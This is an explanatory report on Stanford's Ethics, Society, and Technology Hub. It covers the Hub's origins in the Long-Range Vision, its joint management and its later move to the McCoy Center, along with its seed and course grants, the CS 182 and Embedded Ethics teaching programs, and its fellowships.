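# Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub: its founding, structure and programs

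## Why Stanford set up the Hub, and who ran it

The Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub (the EST Hub, or the Hub) was a temporary, university-wide program at Stanford that aimed to bring ethics into the teaching and research of science and technology. It started around the beginning of 2020, and Stanford expected it to last three to five years. The Hub gave grants, helped put ethics lessons into computer science courses, ran fellowships for students, and supported a review of research proposals for risks to society. Two political scientists, Margaret Levi and Rob Reich, led it. Its programs continue as the Ethics, Society, and Technology Initiatives (EST Initiatives).

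The Hub came out of the Long-Range Vision, a university-wide plan that Stanford's leaders began preparing in 2017. Two existing centers managed the Hub together. One, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, is part of the School of Humanities and Sciences and works on public problems through research, teaching and community engagement. The other, the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), brings scholars together with people from government, industry and civil society to study human behavior and institutions. The Hub also partnered with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a much larger body that opened in March 2019 and funds AI research.

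### From a call for ideas to a launch

President Marc Tessier-Lavigne and Provost Persis Drell began the planning process in April 2017 by inviting the campus to submit ideas. Students, faculty, staff and alumni submitted 2,808 ideas, according to Stanford University's *Stanford president outlines initiatives emerging from long-range planning process* (2018). Four steering groups with 108 members condensed these into 37 white papers, and the university's Executive Cabinet drew a set of initiatives from the papers.

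Tessier-Lavigne presented the result to the faculty's Academic Council on May 17, 2018. *A Vision for Stanford* (2018), the university's fact sheet for that day, listed Ethics, Society & Technology first among three "presidential initiatives." The other two concerned Stanford's engagement with the outside world and diversity on campus. For the ethics initiative, the fact sheet promised only that Stanford would prepare students to deal with the ethical impacts of technology and give faculty and schools the resources to develop new ways of teaching the subject. Tessier-Lavigne told the audience that the whole presentation was a vision and not a detailed plan.

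Nineteen teams were responsible for working out the details, and most began that fall. The deans of Stanford's seven schools appointed the teams' co-chairs, according to Stanford University's *Stanford moves forward with vision for the future* (2018). Some teams went straight to making recommendations, while others first catalogued what the campus was already doing in their area.

By May 2019 the ethics initiative had produced a named project, the Ethics, Society & Technology Hub. Stanford University's *Stanford leaders present plan for implementing the university's long-range vision* (2019) lists the Hub in an area called Navigating the Changing Human Experience, along with a public humanities program and an incubator for arts and culture. HAI and a data science program were in a different area, Shaping the Digital Future. Grouping the Hub with the humanities and arts rather than with computing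 probably made little practical difference. The Hub worked with HAI from early on, and Stanford's later grant calls still described it as part of the presidential initiative.

The Hub's exact launch date is unclear, but it seems to fall between late October 2019 and about March 2020. On October 25, 2019, Liu (2019) wrote in *Introducing Complexity Theory*, a column in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, that the administration was planning the Hub. Stanford announced it publicly on September 17, 2020, in *Ethics, Society and Technology Hub embeds ethics in teaching and research*, and said it had launched before the coronavirus pandemic. By the time of the announcement, the Hub had already awarded money to students, faculty and people developing courses, and had paid for some quick research on the role of technology in the pandemic.

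The Hub also joined work that others had begun. Between 2017 and 2019, Reich, computer scientist Mehran Sahami and political scientist Jeremy Weinstein had rebuilt Stanford's main course on the ethics of computing, and the McCoy Center had introduced a minor in technology ethics in September 2019. Liu, then a student, described a strong sense of urgency on campus but little certainty about how to act on it.

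### What the founders wanted

In its announcement, Stanford University acknowledged that technologies that began with its own students and faculty were linked to problems such as widening inequality, racial bias and loss of privacy. The people behind the Hub gave rather different accounts of what was wrong.

Debra Satz, a philosopher and the dean of the School of Humanities and Sciences, said that Stanford's outstanding ethicists and social scientists "haven't been well integrated" into the teaching of technology or the research on it. Reich wanted Stanford, already widely known for innovation and disruption, to be known as well for understanding the ethical and social side of technology. Levi wanted "culture change in those we touch," with ethics as part of ordinary practice.

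Stanford could address Satz's complaint fairly directly by paying ethicists and engineers to teach and work together, then seeing whether they kept doing it. Levi's ambition is much harder to check. Levi set one countable goal, which was to reach dozens of classes where students meet ethics as a normal part of their education. Levi's other test was whether students, researchers and faculty would conduct research and lead their lives differently, and it is difficult to see what evidence would settle that within five years.

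The broad version of the Hub's mission became official. Stanford University's *Apply for an Ethics, Society, and Technology seed grant* (2020), a call for proposals from fall 2020, described the mission as "a fundamental shift" in how faculty, staff and students think about their part in scientific discovery and technological change, whatever their discipline or career. The fall 2021 call, Stanford University's *Ethics, Society and Technology*, described it as a "culture change" in how Stanford prepares people, now including administrators, to consider the consequences of technology.

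In *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation*, a promotional overview of the Hub with a June 2023 date in its file name, Stanford addressed the suspicion that such a program means to tell people what to think. The Hub would help innovators ask questions about how their work affects society, and would not impose a particular view of right and wrong. Leif Wenar, a philosopher who later succeeded Reich as faculty director of the McCoy Center, made much the same point in *World-First Ethics*, an interview with Chillmon. In his example, a chemistry professor works out a better way to test whether materials are toxic, so that products will do less harm. Someone with training in ethics asks what else the test could do, and whether terrorists could use it to find materials that do more harm. The chemist already knows enough to answer but had not considered the question.

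This restraint suited a program that needed the goodwill of professors in every school. Liu had suggested another reason for it in 2019, which was that ethicists have no more of a ready answer to a problem of algorithmic fairness than engineers do. But asking questions doesn't oblige anyone to act, and people were free to ignore much of the money and help the Hub offered. Two notable exceptions were the ethics teaching inside core computer science courses, which Reich wanted to make "inescapable" for technology majors, and the research review, which researchers must complete before participating funders release a grant.

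### A program built to close

Stanford planned from the outset for the Hub to be temporary. The 2020 announcement described it as one of many Long-Range Vision initiatives that create no new permanent entity. It would run for three to five years, and its activities would eventually move into Stanford's existing institutes, centers and programs. Levi spoke of jump-starting the activity and then making sure it lasted, and both Levi and Reich expected the culture to continue after the Hub closed.

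Provost Drell had already told the Academic Council in May 2019 that the Long-Range Vision would use several kinds of organization, including networks of researchers, hubs, "flexible short-term entities" and longer-term institutes. She said that all of them should complement the existing schools and departments.

HAI, one of the longer-term initiatives, was the first initiative to launch from the same planning process. According to Adams, in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, it began with 200 participating faculty members and a plan to hire at least 20 more. It and a data science institute were to anchor a new 200,000-square-foot building. The Hub's announcement includes no plans for hiring or a new building.

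If Satz was right about the problem, it made sense to set up a lighter coordinating program rather than a new institute. Stanford already employed ethicists, and an institute might have given them another place to talk to each other. A coordinating program with some funding could instead reach engineers through their own courses and grant applications.

The obvious weakness was the reliance on temporary central money. In 2019 Drell was still looking for ways to fund the Long-Range Vision's programs, and suggested gifts, reallocating existing resources and "reabsorption through the schools". Drell also reminded the faculty that Stanford's resources were finite. A program like the Hub would therefore need an existing center willing to take on its work.

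### Who managed it

When the Hub began, Levi directed CASBS and Reich directed the McCoy Center, the two centers that managed it. Reich had also been an associate director of HAI since its launch, so the two leaders held posts in all the organizations the Hub most depended on.

The McCoy Center and CASBS appear to have managed the Hub together from the start, although its later history might suggest that it always sat inside the McCoy Center. In the September 2020 announcement, Stanford credited the Long-Range Vision with launching the Hub and mentioned both leaders' directorships, but did not place the Hub in either center. The seed grant call that followed within weeks is the clearest source. In it, Stanford described the Hub as "jointly managed" by the two centers and as a creation of the Presidential Initiative on Ethics, Society, and Technology. The McCoy Center gives the same account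 in *Ashlyn Jaeger*, its profile of the Hub's program manager.

The Hub is best described as a presidential initiative that two centers managed jointly, though some of the daily work seems to have been based at the McCoy Center. Jaeger, a sociologist with a doctorate from the University of California, Davis, joined that center in 2020 to manage the Hub. The 2023 overview directs readers to a Hub page on the McCoy Center's website.

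A governance committee with faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools sat above the staff. It reviewed applications for research money, according to the fall 2021 call, and for new courses, according to the spring 2022 call in Stanford University's *Ethics, Society and Technology*. Stanford did not name the members or mention any other task for them in either call. It is unclear how far the committee steered the Hub as a whole and how far Levi and Reich ran it themselves.

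The wider circle of professors is easier to trace through shared projects, and it was a small one in which the same people turn up repeatedly:

- Political science supplied both leaders, as well as Weinstein, who taught the computing ethics course with Reich and Sahami.
- From philosophy came Satz, who spoke for the Hub at its announcement, and later Wenar.
- In computer science there was Sahami, and also Michael Bernstein, one of four chairs of a new ethics board that reviewed applications for HAI's 2020 grants. An early Hub grant helped support the board.
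- Medicine's link was David Magnus, a professor of biomedical ethics and director of the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics. Magnus chaired the same board with Bernstein, Levi and Satz, as Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020) records.

The communication department has a looser connection to the Hub. *Faculty*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, lists the department's Harry and Norman Chandler Professor as a member of the center's advisory council, along with the chair of computer science and a professor of public interest law. The council advises the center on all its work, so a seat on it does not show that a professor took part in the Hub.

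### From Hub to Initiatives

Stanford used the name "Hub" in the spring 2022 call and the June 2023 overview. By April 2024, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society had replaced it with "Initiatives." A copy of the center's *Staff* page from that month lists Jaeger as associate director of the Ethics, Society, and Technology Initiatives and gives two colleagues corresponding titles. A copy of its *Margaret Levi* page from the same month gives Levi the title "Past EST Hub Co-Director." The name most likely changed between June 2023 and April 2024.

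Both ends of that window are uncertain. A date in a file name is weak evidence of when someone wrote a document, and university web pages often lag behind events. For instance, *Margaret Levi*, a page from the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, lists her as both co-director of the Hub and professor emerita. But the timing does match the original plan, since three to five years from a launch around the start of 2020 would put the Hub's end between early 2023 and early 2025.

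Stanford University's *Ethics, Society and Technology Rolling Grant*, an undated call from after the name change, repeats the fall 2021 aims almost word for word, with "Initiatives" in place of "Hub." But it omits the governance committee from the seven schools and the offer of outreach support from the Office of the President. The page may just have been shortened, but the omissions would also make sense if a program of the president's office had become a program of one center, which is how the McCoy Center now presents it.

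The McCoy Center took in a large share of the Hub's activities, which Stanford had expected in 2020 to spread among its institutes, centers and programs. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics, Society, & Technology Initiatives* describes the center as the home of these activities and sorts them into student opportunities, career pathways, education programs and research support. By August 2026, this section of the website menu on the center's *Student Staff* page listed fellowships, the technology ethics minor, the computer science teaching program, the research review, a collection of case studies and a course for working professionals. The arrangement technically fits Stanford's plan, since the McCoy Center existed long before the Hub, but it has a standing staff and a director and has already lasted longer than the five-year limit Stanford set for the Hub.

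As of 2026, Reich is faculty director of the EST Initiatives, and Jaeger, previously associate director, is director. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *People* page also lists Davey Kim as assistant director and Alexandra Cambra as program manager. Anne Newman, the center's executive director, heads the computer science teaching program. Betsy Rajala is program director for the research review, and Manuela Travaglianti leads work on an ethics toolkit. The center still featured the EST Initiatives on its home page in fall 2026.

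The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Rob Reich* page notes that he was on public service leave in 2024. Wenar has since taken over as director of the whole center, according to its *Leif Wenar* page. In Chillmon's interview, from about the time of the handover, Wenar named artificial intelligence, climate change and political polarization as three subjects for the center's coming years. Levi no longer directs CASBS and has retired from the political science faculty, but remains a co-director of the research review.

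## Grants for research, student projects and new courses

The Hub used grants to reach people across Stanford who already had a project or a course in mind. It gave seed grants for research and other group projects, curriculum development grants, and a one-time set of rapid response grants in 2020 for work on COVID-19. Rolling grants, open to applications year-round, came later under the EST Initiatives.

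### Seed grants

In its fall 2020 call, Stanford University offered up to $25,000 per project and invited anyone on campus, including undergraduates, to apply by January 21, 2021. Applicants could attend two online information sessions, one of which gave them a chance to talk with past grant recipients. In the fall 2021 call, Stanford required students to have a faculty sponsor, who had to provide a letter of endorsement and was expected to meet with them as needed during the project. That call listed no maximum grant, and amounts would depend on each project's budget.

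The grants were meant to help teams win larger grants from outside funders. A team could use the money to work out an idea, gather preliminary data or continue a collaboration. Under the fall 2021 rules, teams could spend it on workshops and conferences, research assistants, equipment, software, websites, archival collections and materials. Stanford listed no prohibited expenses. Teams in that round had the 2022 calendar year to use the money.

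The Hub's governance committee judged proposals on creativity, impact and feasibility. Creativity meant a new contribution to understanding, evaluating or teaching the ethical side of science and technology, impact meant inspiring action across the university or outside it, and feasibility meant that the project had to be ready to apply for external funding by the end of the grant. Stanford also favored projects that involved students, crossed disciplines, focused on reducing the harms of technology and would continue after the grant ended. It also wanted teams to think about diversity, including who did the work, who got paid for it and whose data they used.

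The questions Stanford suggested to applicants included whether the university should train students to be whistleblowers and how to tell genuine corporate social responsibility from a public relations ploy.

It is unclear whether the first recipients faced the same rules. Stanford described all 11 first-year projects in September 2020, before it issued the fall call with the $25,000 ceiling. Those projects included a student magazine and a documentary film, which seem unusual choices for a research funder.

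### Rolling grants

Rolling grants range from $1,000 to $25,000, and both individuals and groups can apply, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics, Society, & Tech Rolling Grant* page. The criteria are nearly the same as those for the seed grants.

Students may have lost eligibility in the change. The center still describes the grants on its page as an opportunity for members of the Stanford community, but the university's funding portal lists only faculty, postdocs and staff as eligible. Graduate students can get separate, much smaller grants. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics Small Grants for Graduate Students*, they can receive up to $1,000 for an event or program, and some can receive up to $2,000 for research. The center lists six research grants and one event grant for 2025–26. Kevin Klyman, a recipient in 2024–25, was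 building a test of whether large language models follow the ethical guidelines their developers write for them.

The rolling grants were probably still available in 2026, but the evidence is mixed. The center was inviting applications in September 2025, and in March 2026 the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics, Society, & Technology Initiatives* page still mentioned funding as part of its research support. The university's funding portal is a poor guide to what was open, because in April 2026 its Stanford EST Hub entries still invited applications for the old seed and course grants as well. GrantForward, a database of research funding, had no active grants from the EST Initiatives in June 2026, but its entry for the program dated from April 2025, and an outside database could easily miss a small internal scheme.

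### Course grants

Faculty and lecturers could apply for curriculum development grants, alone or in teams. In the spring 2022 call, teams could include people from industry, government, civil society and other universities, provided someone at Stanford sponsored them. The Hub also offered to introduce professors to possible teaching partners in other departments, in direct response to Satz's complaint that ethicists and technologists taught separately.

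Grants could support a new course or a new module in an existing one. Stanford gave priority to ambitious proposals that would reach many students and address ethics throughout the course, and it cited the team-taught computing course CS 182 as a model. It also wanted applicants to use grant money to pay students to help develop or run the course. Grants could also pay for guest speakers, field trips and new case studies, preferably ones that other teachers could reuse freely.

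Professors could not use the money for summer salaries or for regular course updates, which Stanford considers part of their normal work. The rule on course updates is somewhat open to interpretation, since adding an ethics module to an old course could also count as an update. Stanford did not state an amount for these grants.

By 2023 there was also a program for teachers, the EST Faculty College. In its overview from that year, Stanford University said the college gave small faculty teams money, space and time to develop new ways of teaching the subject. Like the seed grants, it was meant to prepare some teams to seek larger grants from foundations or government agencies.

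### Who won the grants

The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Past Collaborative Research & Projects* lists 32 project grants over three years: 11 for 2020–21, nine for 2021–22 and 12 for 2022–23. It lists four COVID-19 grants separately. The list ends with 2022–23, so it doesn't show who received rolling grants.

In its September 2020 announcement, Stanford described seven of the 11 first-year projects as student proposals and the other four, including the ethics review board, as the work of faculty teams. Of the student projects, only a fellowship program run by the group CS+Social Good won a second project grant.

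Many of the projects concerned AI, social media or data, but others had little to do with software. One team planned a summit where fossil fuel executives would discuss their industry's future and commit to investing in technology to reverse carbon emissions. Other projects covered the ethics of nuclear weapons, responsibility for cleaning up space debris, and bioengineering for high school students from underserved communities. In 2022–23, about half the grants mainly funded workshops, panels and similar gatherings. Such events suit a program meant to change a culture, though a panel discussion leaves less to evaluate than a paper or software does.

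The same few professors appear repeatedly here too. Jeffrey Hancock, a communication professor, led one of the 36 projects and collaborated on three more, and Bernstein also took part in four. Levi was a project lead on two. Reich collaborated on the documentary, and Jaeger on a student committee for public interest technology. Some overlap was hard to avoid in a small field, but neither the fall 2020 nor the fall 2021 call includes a rule about applications from the people who ran the program.

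The course grants covered a wider range of fields and took ethics teaching beyond computer science, as Reich had said the Hub wanted to do. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Past Curriculum Development* lists 19, without dates, but omits at least one, a class on digital technology and civil society that Stanford had announced in September 2020. The course leaders came from law, medicine, psychology, geophysics, materials science, theater and other fields. Only one, Dan Jurafsky, had a post in computer science, although a psychiatrist also planned a lesson on youth mental health for the introductory course on human-computer interaction.

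Neither list includes the amount any project received, and Stanford's 2023 overview has no total for the grants and no assessment of them. If the $25,000 ceiling applied to all 21 seed grants listed for 2021–22 and 2022–23, they totaled at most $525,000.

Most entries are proposals in the teams' own words, so results are harder to trace than plans. One exception is a conference on the duties of social media companies in countering false information about COVID-19 vaccines. The center's entry links to a full recording, which shows that the event took place but not whether any company changed its practices as a result.

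### From proposals to results

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) received one of the Hub's grants. Students and faculty founded it in January 2020 to reduce risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently damage its prospects, such as pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced AI. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, it grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction", a course by Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who works on science, technology and society. Twenty undergraduates did research in its first summer program in 2020. The students who won the Hub grant were planning a second round for that winter and a conference for the spring.

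SERI was still active in 2026. The website menu on its *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* page includes student projects from summer 2021 and the proceedings of conferences in 2023 and 2024. For summer 2026, SERI offered students ten weeks of full-time research with a mentor, according to the *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* page of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The program for SERI's 2026 symposium listed Reich in a session on the effects of AI on society.

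The Hub probably deserves only a little of the credit for SERI's outside funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, recommended $1.5 million over two years for SERI, which is 60 times the Hub's maximum seed grant. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records another $210,000 in May 2021 for summer stipends. SERI therefore found outside money, as a seed grant is supposed to help a project do. But Open Philanthropy also mentions support from December 2019, well before the Hub announced its first awards, so SERI's backers may have noticed it without the Hub's help.

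CS+Social Good's fellowship program pays living and work costs for undergraduates who spend nine weeks at organizations using technology for social purposes. The group reported more than 24 fellows over four years in its 2020–21 application to the Hub, and more than 30 over five years in its 2022–23 application. Both times it sought money to help meet fast-growing demand, but the totals suggest a steady pace of about six fellows a year. They are too imprecise to rule out some growth, and they predate any effect of the second grant.

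Projects funded by the COVID-19 grants had to produce results quickly. A medical team planned to ask 24 Stanford patients, from four ethnic groups and with different kinds of insurance, to photograph their lives before, during and after the illness and then discuss the pictures. A theater professor worked with engineers on tools for performing plays online. A third grant expanded a student-organized course on the pandemic, which had been put together in under ten days in spring 2020 and had drawn hundreds of students.

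Hancock's grant was for a study of "Zoom fatigue," the exhaustion people reported after long periods of video calls. With Jeremy Bailenson and three other colleagues, Hancock planned to use surveys to study how videoconferencing affects loneliness and well-being over months or longer, and how and why it tires people. The first question was harder to answer in 2020 because almost everyone who moved their social life onto video calls did so during lockdowns. Lockdowns could also make people lonely, and it would be difficult to separate their effects from those of the calls using a survey. The team hoped to produce practical guidelines for families, businesses and schools.

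The Stanford Tech History Project was unusual because students used university money to investigate the university. Julia Ingram and Nik Marda planned to recruit students with inside knowledge of ten areas, including funding, recruitment, diversity and ethics, to document how technology at Stanford had changed over a decade. These students would analyze historical data, interview alumni and faculty, and publish a report with recommendations in spring 2021. Ingram and Marda wanted the recommendations to protect Stanford's standing as a center of innovation and balance the competing interests of outside parties. Those aims could easily conflict, for example if a company that paid for research also wanted to influence it.

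Jurafsky's course grant was for something much smaller and perhaps easier to keep going. CS 124, "From Languages to Information," introduces mainly second- and third-year students to the methods behind search engines, chatbots and recommendation systems. Jurafsky planned to put most of the new material into the days when students already worked in small groups. They would discuss offensive search results, sexist chatbots, recommendations that lead people toward increasingly extreme content, and bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer learns from large amounts of text to represent the meanings of words. They would also learn the Belmont principles, a standard framework for research ethics based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. As part of a technical course, the material would reach students who had never signed up for an ethics class.

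Edwards instead developed three new one-credit courses on race in science, technology and medicine, one for each quarter of the academic year. Eighteen other campus units co-sponsored them, and the talks were to be online and open to everyone at Stanford. Edwards hoped the courses would lead to a permanent one. The Hub then gave Aileen Robinson, a theater scholar, a grant to develop performance-based methods for a recurring undergraduate course that would build on the series.

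Two of the course grants included plans to measure what students learned. Melissa Ko, in bioengineering, planned to find out whether undergraduates were meeting the department's goals for ethical thinking, then design teaching materials based on the results. Lars Osterberg and Candice Kim, in medicine, planned to use surveys, interviews and focus groups to evaluate a curriculum on bias and self-reflection already being introduced to all Stanford medical students.

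## Ethics teaching in computer science, and fellowships

The Hub's course grants depended on professors volunteering to change their courses. Reich and Sahami have led two larger efforts in computer science. CS 182 is a full course on ethics, policy and technology that students choose to take. Embedded Ethics adds short lessons to the core courses that computer science students already take.

### CS 182

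Reich, Sahami and Weinstein first taught the course in winter 2019 as CS 181, and it became CS 182 the following year. In The Stanford Daily's *Tracking the ethics and technology curriculum at Stanford* (2021), Reich described the aim as having students from different fields "in dialogue with one another in the same class." Reich didn't want to simply send computing students to a philosophy class.

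Students therefore write code, policy papers and philosophy papers. In the first year they drafted a memo advising Stanford's leaders on how to regulate driverless vehicles on campus, according to Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* (2019). They also studied the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended partly on a company's secret formula for predicting reoffending. The investigative news organization ProPublica had found that the formula gave Black people disproportionately high risk scores, and the students worked with the same data.

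They learned that police stop and arrest some groups more often than others, so a model trained on arrest records can repeat the pattern. Removing race from the data may not help much, because ZIP codes in a segregated city can reveal nearly the same information. Some programmers would argue that including race makes the predictions more accurate and therefore fairer.

By winter 2026, Reich and Sahami were teaching the course without Weinstein. In the slides for their opening lecture, Reich and Sahami's *CS 182*, they match each topic with a value, a technical approach and a policy:

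| Topic | Value | Technical approach | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | Fairness | Building fairness into algorithms | Defendants' right to due process |
| Face recognition software | Privacy | Adding noise to data to protect individuals | California's consumer privacy law |
| Social media platforms | Free speech | Moderating what users post | Changes to the Communications Decency Act |
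| Generative AI | Openness | Testing models against benchmarks | SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California |

The grade in the standard version of the course has five equal parts of 20%, according to the winter 2026 syllabus, Reich and Sahami's *CS182*: the two coding assignments combined, the philosophy paper, the group policy assignment, the final reflection and class participation. The philosophy paper is 1,800 to 2,200 words on one of several set topics, and graders won't see students' names, according to Stanford University's *Philosophy Essay Assignment*.

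The Daily counted 2,465 enrollments in technology ethics courses in 2019–20, against 36,614 in technology courses. Over the previous decade, enrollment had grown by 39% in technology ethics courses and 55% in technology courses. The student journalists sorted courses by keywords such as "society" and "technology," so the counts are rough, and the ethics count may well include courses with little ethics in them.

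### Embedded Ethics

Computer scientist Barbara Grosz and philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded Ethics at Harvard in 2017. Grosz had been teaching an elective on the ethics of intelligent systems, and more than 140 students applied in its second year. But Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) reported in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students committed to ethical reasoning "quickly lost sight of these considerations" when they had a technical problem to solve. The Harvard team wanted to make ethical thinking a habit by raising it repeatedly in the courses where students learned to build things.

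In spring 2017, one philosophy doctoral student developed ethics modules for four courses in Harvard's pilot program. The pilot had covered 14 courses by spring 2018. By spring 2023, the program had grown to 47 courses and 9,500 students, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023).

Stanford started its version in fall 2020 with help from the Harvard group. The McCoy Center, HAI and the computer science department ran it together, and a member of HAI's advisory board paid for it. Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020) sets out a cautious start, with modules in one course that fall and in two courses in each of the next two quarters. Early sources spell the name "Embedded EthiCS," where the last two letters stand for computer science.

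The first fellow, Kathleen Creel, had degrees in computer science and philosophy and had worked as a software engineer. Creel had worked on nine courses when the two-year fellowship ended in 2022, according to Stanford News' *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*. The courses included introductory programming (CS 106A and CS 106B), computer systems (CS 107), probability (CS 109), algorithms (CS 161), artificial intelligence (CS 221) and design for behavior change (CS 47B).

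The fellows are postdoctoral researchers who split their time equally between the program and their own research. For 2024–25, Stanford planned to hire one or two, at an expected salary of $75,000, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Application Process for Embedded Ethics Fellowship*. Candidates could come from philosophy, law, political science and a few other fields, but the center preferred those with a computer science background. Fellows also train the course assistants, which matters in large courses where students get much of their help from assistants.

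### How a fellow and an instructor build a module

Grosz and colleagues describe the process at Harvard in some detail, and Stanford's appears to be similar:

1. The fellow and the instructor find a topic in the course that raises an ethical question.
2. They develop case studies for one or two class sessions.
3. The fellow prepares and leads the sessions, and designs an assignment and a way to assess it.
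4. The fellow, the course assistants or other students grade the work.

The Harvard team concluded that instructors should help design the module, attend the session, mention ethics at other points in the course, and count the assignment toward the grade, even if only slightly. Creel wanted to go further at Stanford and spread ethics through the whole quarter, sometimes for only a minute at a time.

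CS 107 is a good example because it is mostly about how computers execute programs, and ethics has no obvious place in it. Creel, lecturer Nick Troccoli and course assistant Brynne Hurst began with an existing assignment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its code. They gave the exercise a new story in which a bank hires the students as security researchers after a data breach.

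The students first had to find out how the breach happened. They then looked at how someone could combine the stolen data with public information to learn customers' secrets. For instance, a record with no name might still contain a ZIP code and a date of birth, which a thief could look for in public information.

Creel's lecture covered this problem and several ways to think about privacy, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results drawn from a database so that they barely depend on whether any one person is in it. Finally, the students recommended ways to protect the bank's data better. Another version of the lecture, Stanford Computer Science's *Reverse Engineering, Privacy and Trust*, accompanies an assignment in which students find and exploit weaknesses in a cash machine's software.

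The ethical question here comes from the technical skill, since students learn to break into a system and then have to consider who gets hurt. The CS 161 module is similar. Students design an algorithm that chooses warehouse locations and decides which customers get one-day delivery. Optimizing for cost and existing demand can exclude Black neighborhoods that lenders historically refused to serve. Students then write a second algorithm that also aims for even coverage, and discuss what equity and inclusion mean to them.

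Other lessons are less tightly integrated. In the CS 106A schedule in Stanford University's *Ethics*, ethics questions about encryption follow a coding assignment on the same subject. But the second-to-last lecture is called "Ethics" and looks rather like the separate ethics day that Creel was trying to avoid.

### Reach, evidence and complaints

Thousands of undergraduates take the core courses each year, according to *Embedded Ethics*, a page by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. This figure seems to describe enrollment, so a student who takes three of the courses could be counted three times. It doesn't show how many different students completed a module.

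Stanford does not seem to have published an evaluation of what its students learned. Two students who took CS 106A praised the ethics content to the Daily in 2021, and one thought that writing out answers made the assignments more powerful. At Harvard, more than 80% of the students who answered surveys in each pilot course found the sessions interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in future computer science courses. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether students will apply the lessons at work. Researchers at Northeastern University, which has run similar modules since 2019, called their study, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), "merely an early step" toward showing that the approach succeeds.

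Stanford's ethics programming has also drawn criticism on campus. The Stanford Daily, in an article apparently from 2023, described it as "largely voluntary," which is fair for the fellowships, grants and elective courses. Newman answered that Embedded Ethics reaches students beyond those already interested in the subject.

Mav Levin, a computer science student, thought ethics was important and enjoyed the more technical parts of the modules, but strongly disliked "the parts that are vague and repetitive." The article includes no direct reply from the program.

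The design relies on raising ethics repeatedly, so some repetition is expected. After a student complained early on that two modules overlapped, the Harvard team planned weekly meetings to coordinate them. Vagueness may be harder to fix. In Stanford University's *Ethics on the brain*, Embedded Ethics fellow Daniel Webber said that people in technology often think ethical questions are much easier than they are, and that he hoped the program would teach students to recognize the complexity. Students who want a problem with a solution could easily find this complexity frustrating.

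Staffing is probably also a constraint. In April 2026, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society listed only one Embedded Ethics fellow, Wanheng Hu. If the half-time arrangement still applied, Hu had little time to tailor material to nine or more courses, even with help from course assistants.

Others have tried to extend the work beyond the core undergraduate courses. Quinn Waeiss, a postdoctoral fellow in biomedical ethics, added a mock version of Stanford's ethics review of research to CS 247A, a course on design for AI. The EST Faculty College supported small teams of teachers with broader ideas. It may have ended, since the current summary of technology programs on the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's home page doesn't include it.

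### Fellowships for students

The student fellowships began in 2023 and combine teaching with paid summer work. In arguing for them, Reich said that governments and technology companies have traditionally had to hire one person for technical knowledge and another for policy. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Fellowship program positions students to lead at intersection of public policy*, Reich hoped that Stanford's graduates would have both kinds of knowledge. Jaeger gave a more practical reason, that discussing ethics in theory is very different from negotiating a real issue inside a company.

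In its June 2023 overview, Stanford University called the undergraduate program "EST Fellowships" and required two courses on ethics, policy and technology before the internship. The program is now part of the Tech Ethics and Policy (TEP) Summer Fellowships. In its 2026 rules, published in *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society requires only one course, a spring course on careers in the field, and strongly recommends a second from a list that includes CS 182.

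Fellows then work at least 35 hours a week for nine weeks at a company, nonprofit or public agency. Those with unpaid placements receive $8,000, and up to $2,000 more if they qualify for extra support.

The center advertises 20 to 25 undergraduate places. Its April 2026 people page lists 19 fellows, but they are the same 19 students listed in *2025 Tech Ethics and Policy Summer Fellowships* (2025), by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, so 19 is the size of the 2025 group. The program is open to every major, but 13 of the 19 were studying computer science or symbolic systems, an interdisciplinary major that includes computing and philosophy.

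The fellows worked at 12 organizations. Four went to the California Department of Technology. Two of them were to help write a framework for responsible use of new technologies, and the other two were to experiment with using AI in public services. Other hosts included Patreon, the Mozilla Foundation, Consumer Reports and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Stanford University's *2026 Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships* lists 15 partners, many of which offer remote work.

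HAI sponsors the graduate track, which has sent students with technical training to Congress, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The track had 10 to 15 places and offered better terms than the undergraduate program, with a $10,000 stipend, housing and a return flight. It will not run in 2027, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships*. HAI gives no reason, and on the same page it still describes the need for technical talent in government as increasingly urgent.

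Evidence about what fellows do after the program is mostly anecdotal. Ayesha Khawaja, a former fellow who became a software engineer at a legal services company, said that a background in ethics and related subjects made it comfortable to raise concerns about products. This is close to the program's goal, though Stanford chose the example.

### Fellowships for people already in the field

The Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellowship is for mid-career professionals, most of whom keep their jobs during it. Seven people joined the first group in early 2025, and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Welcoming our 2026 Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellows* lists 13 fellows in the second. Businessman Frank McCourt funds the program through Stanford's partnership with the Project Liberty Institute, which also helps pay for the student fellowships.

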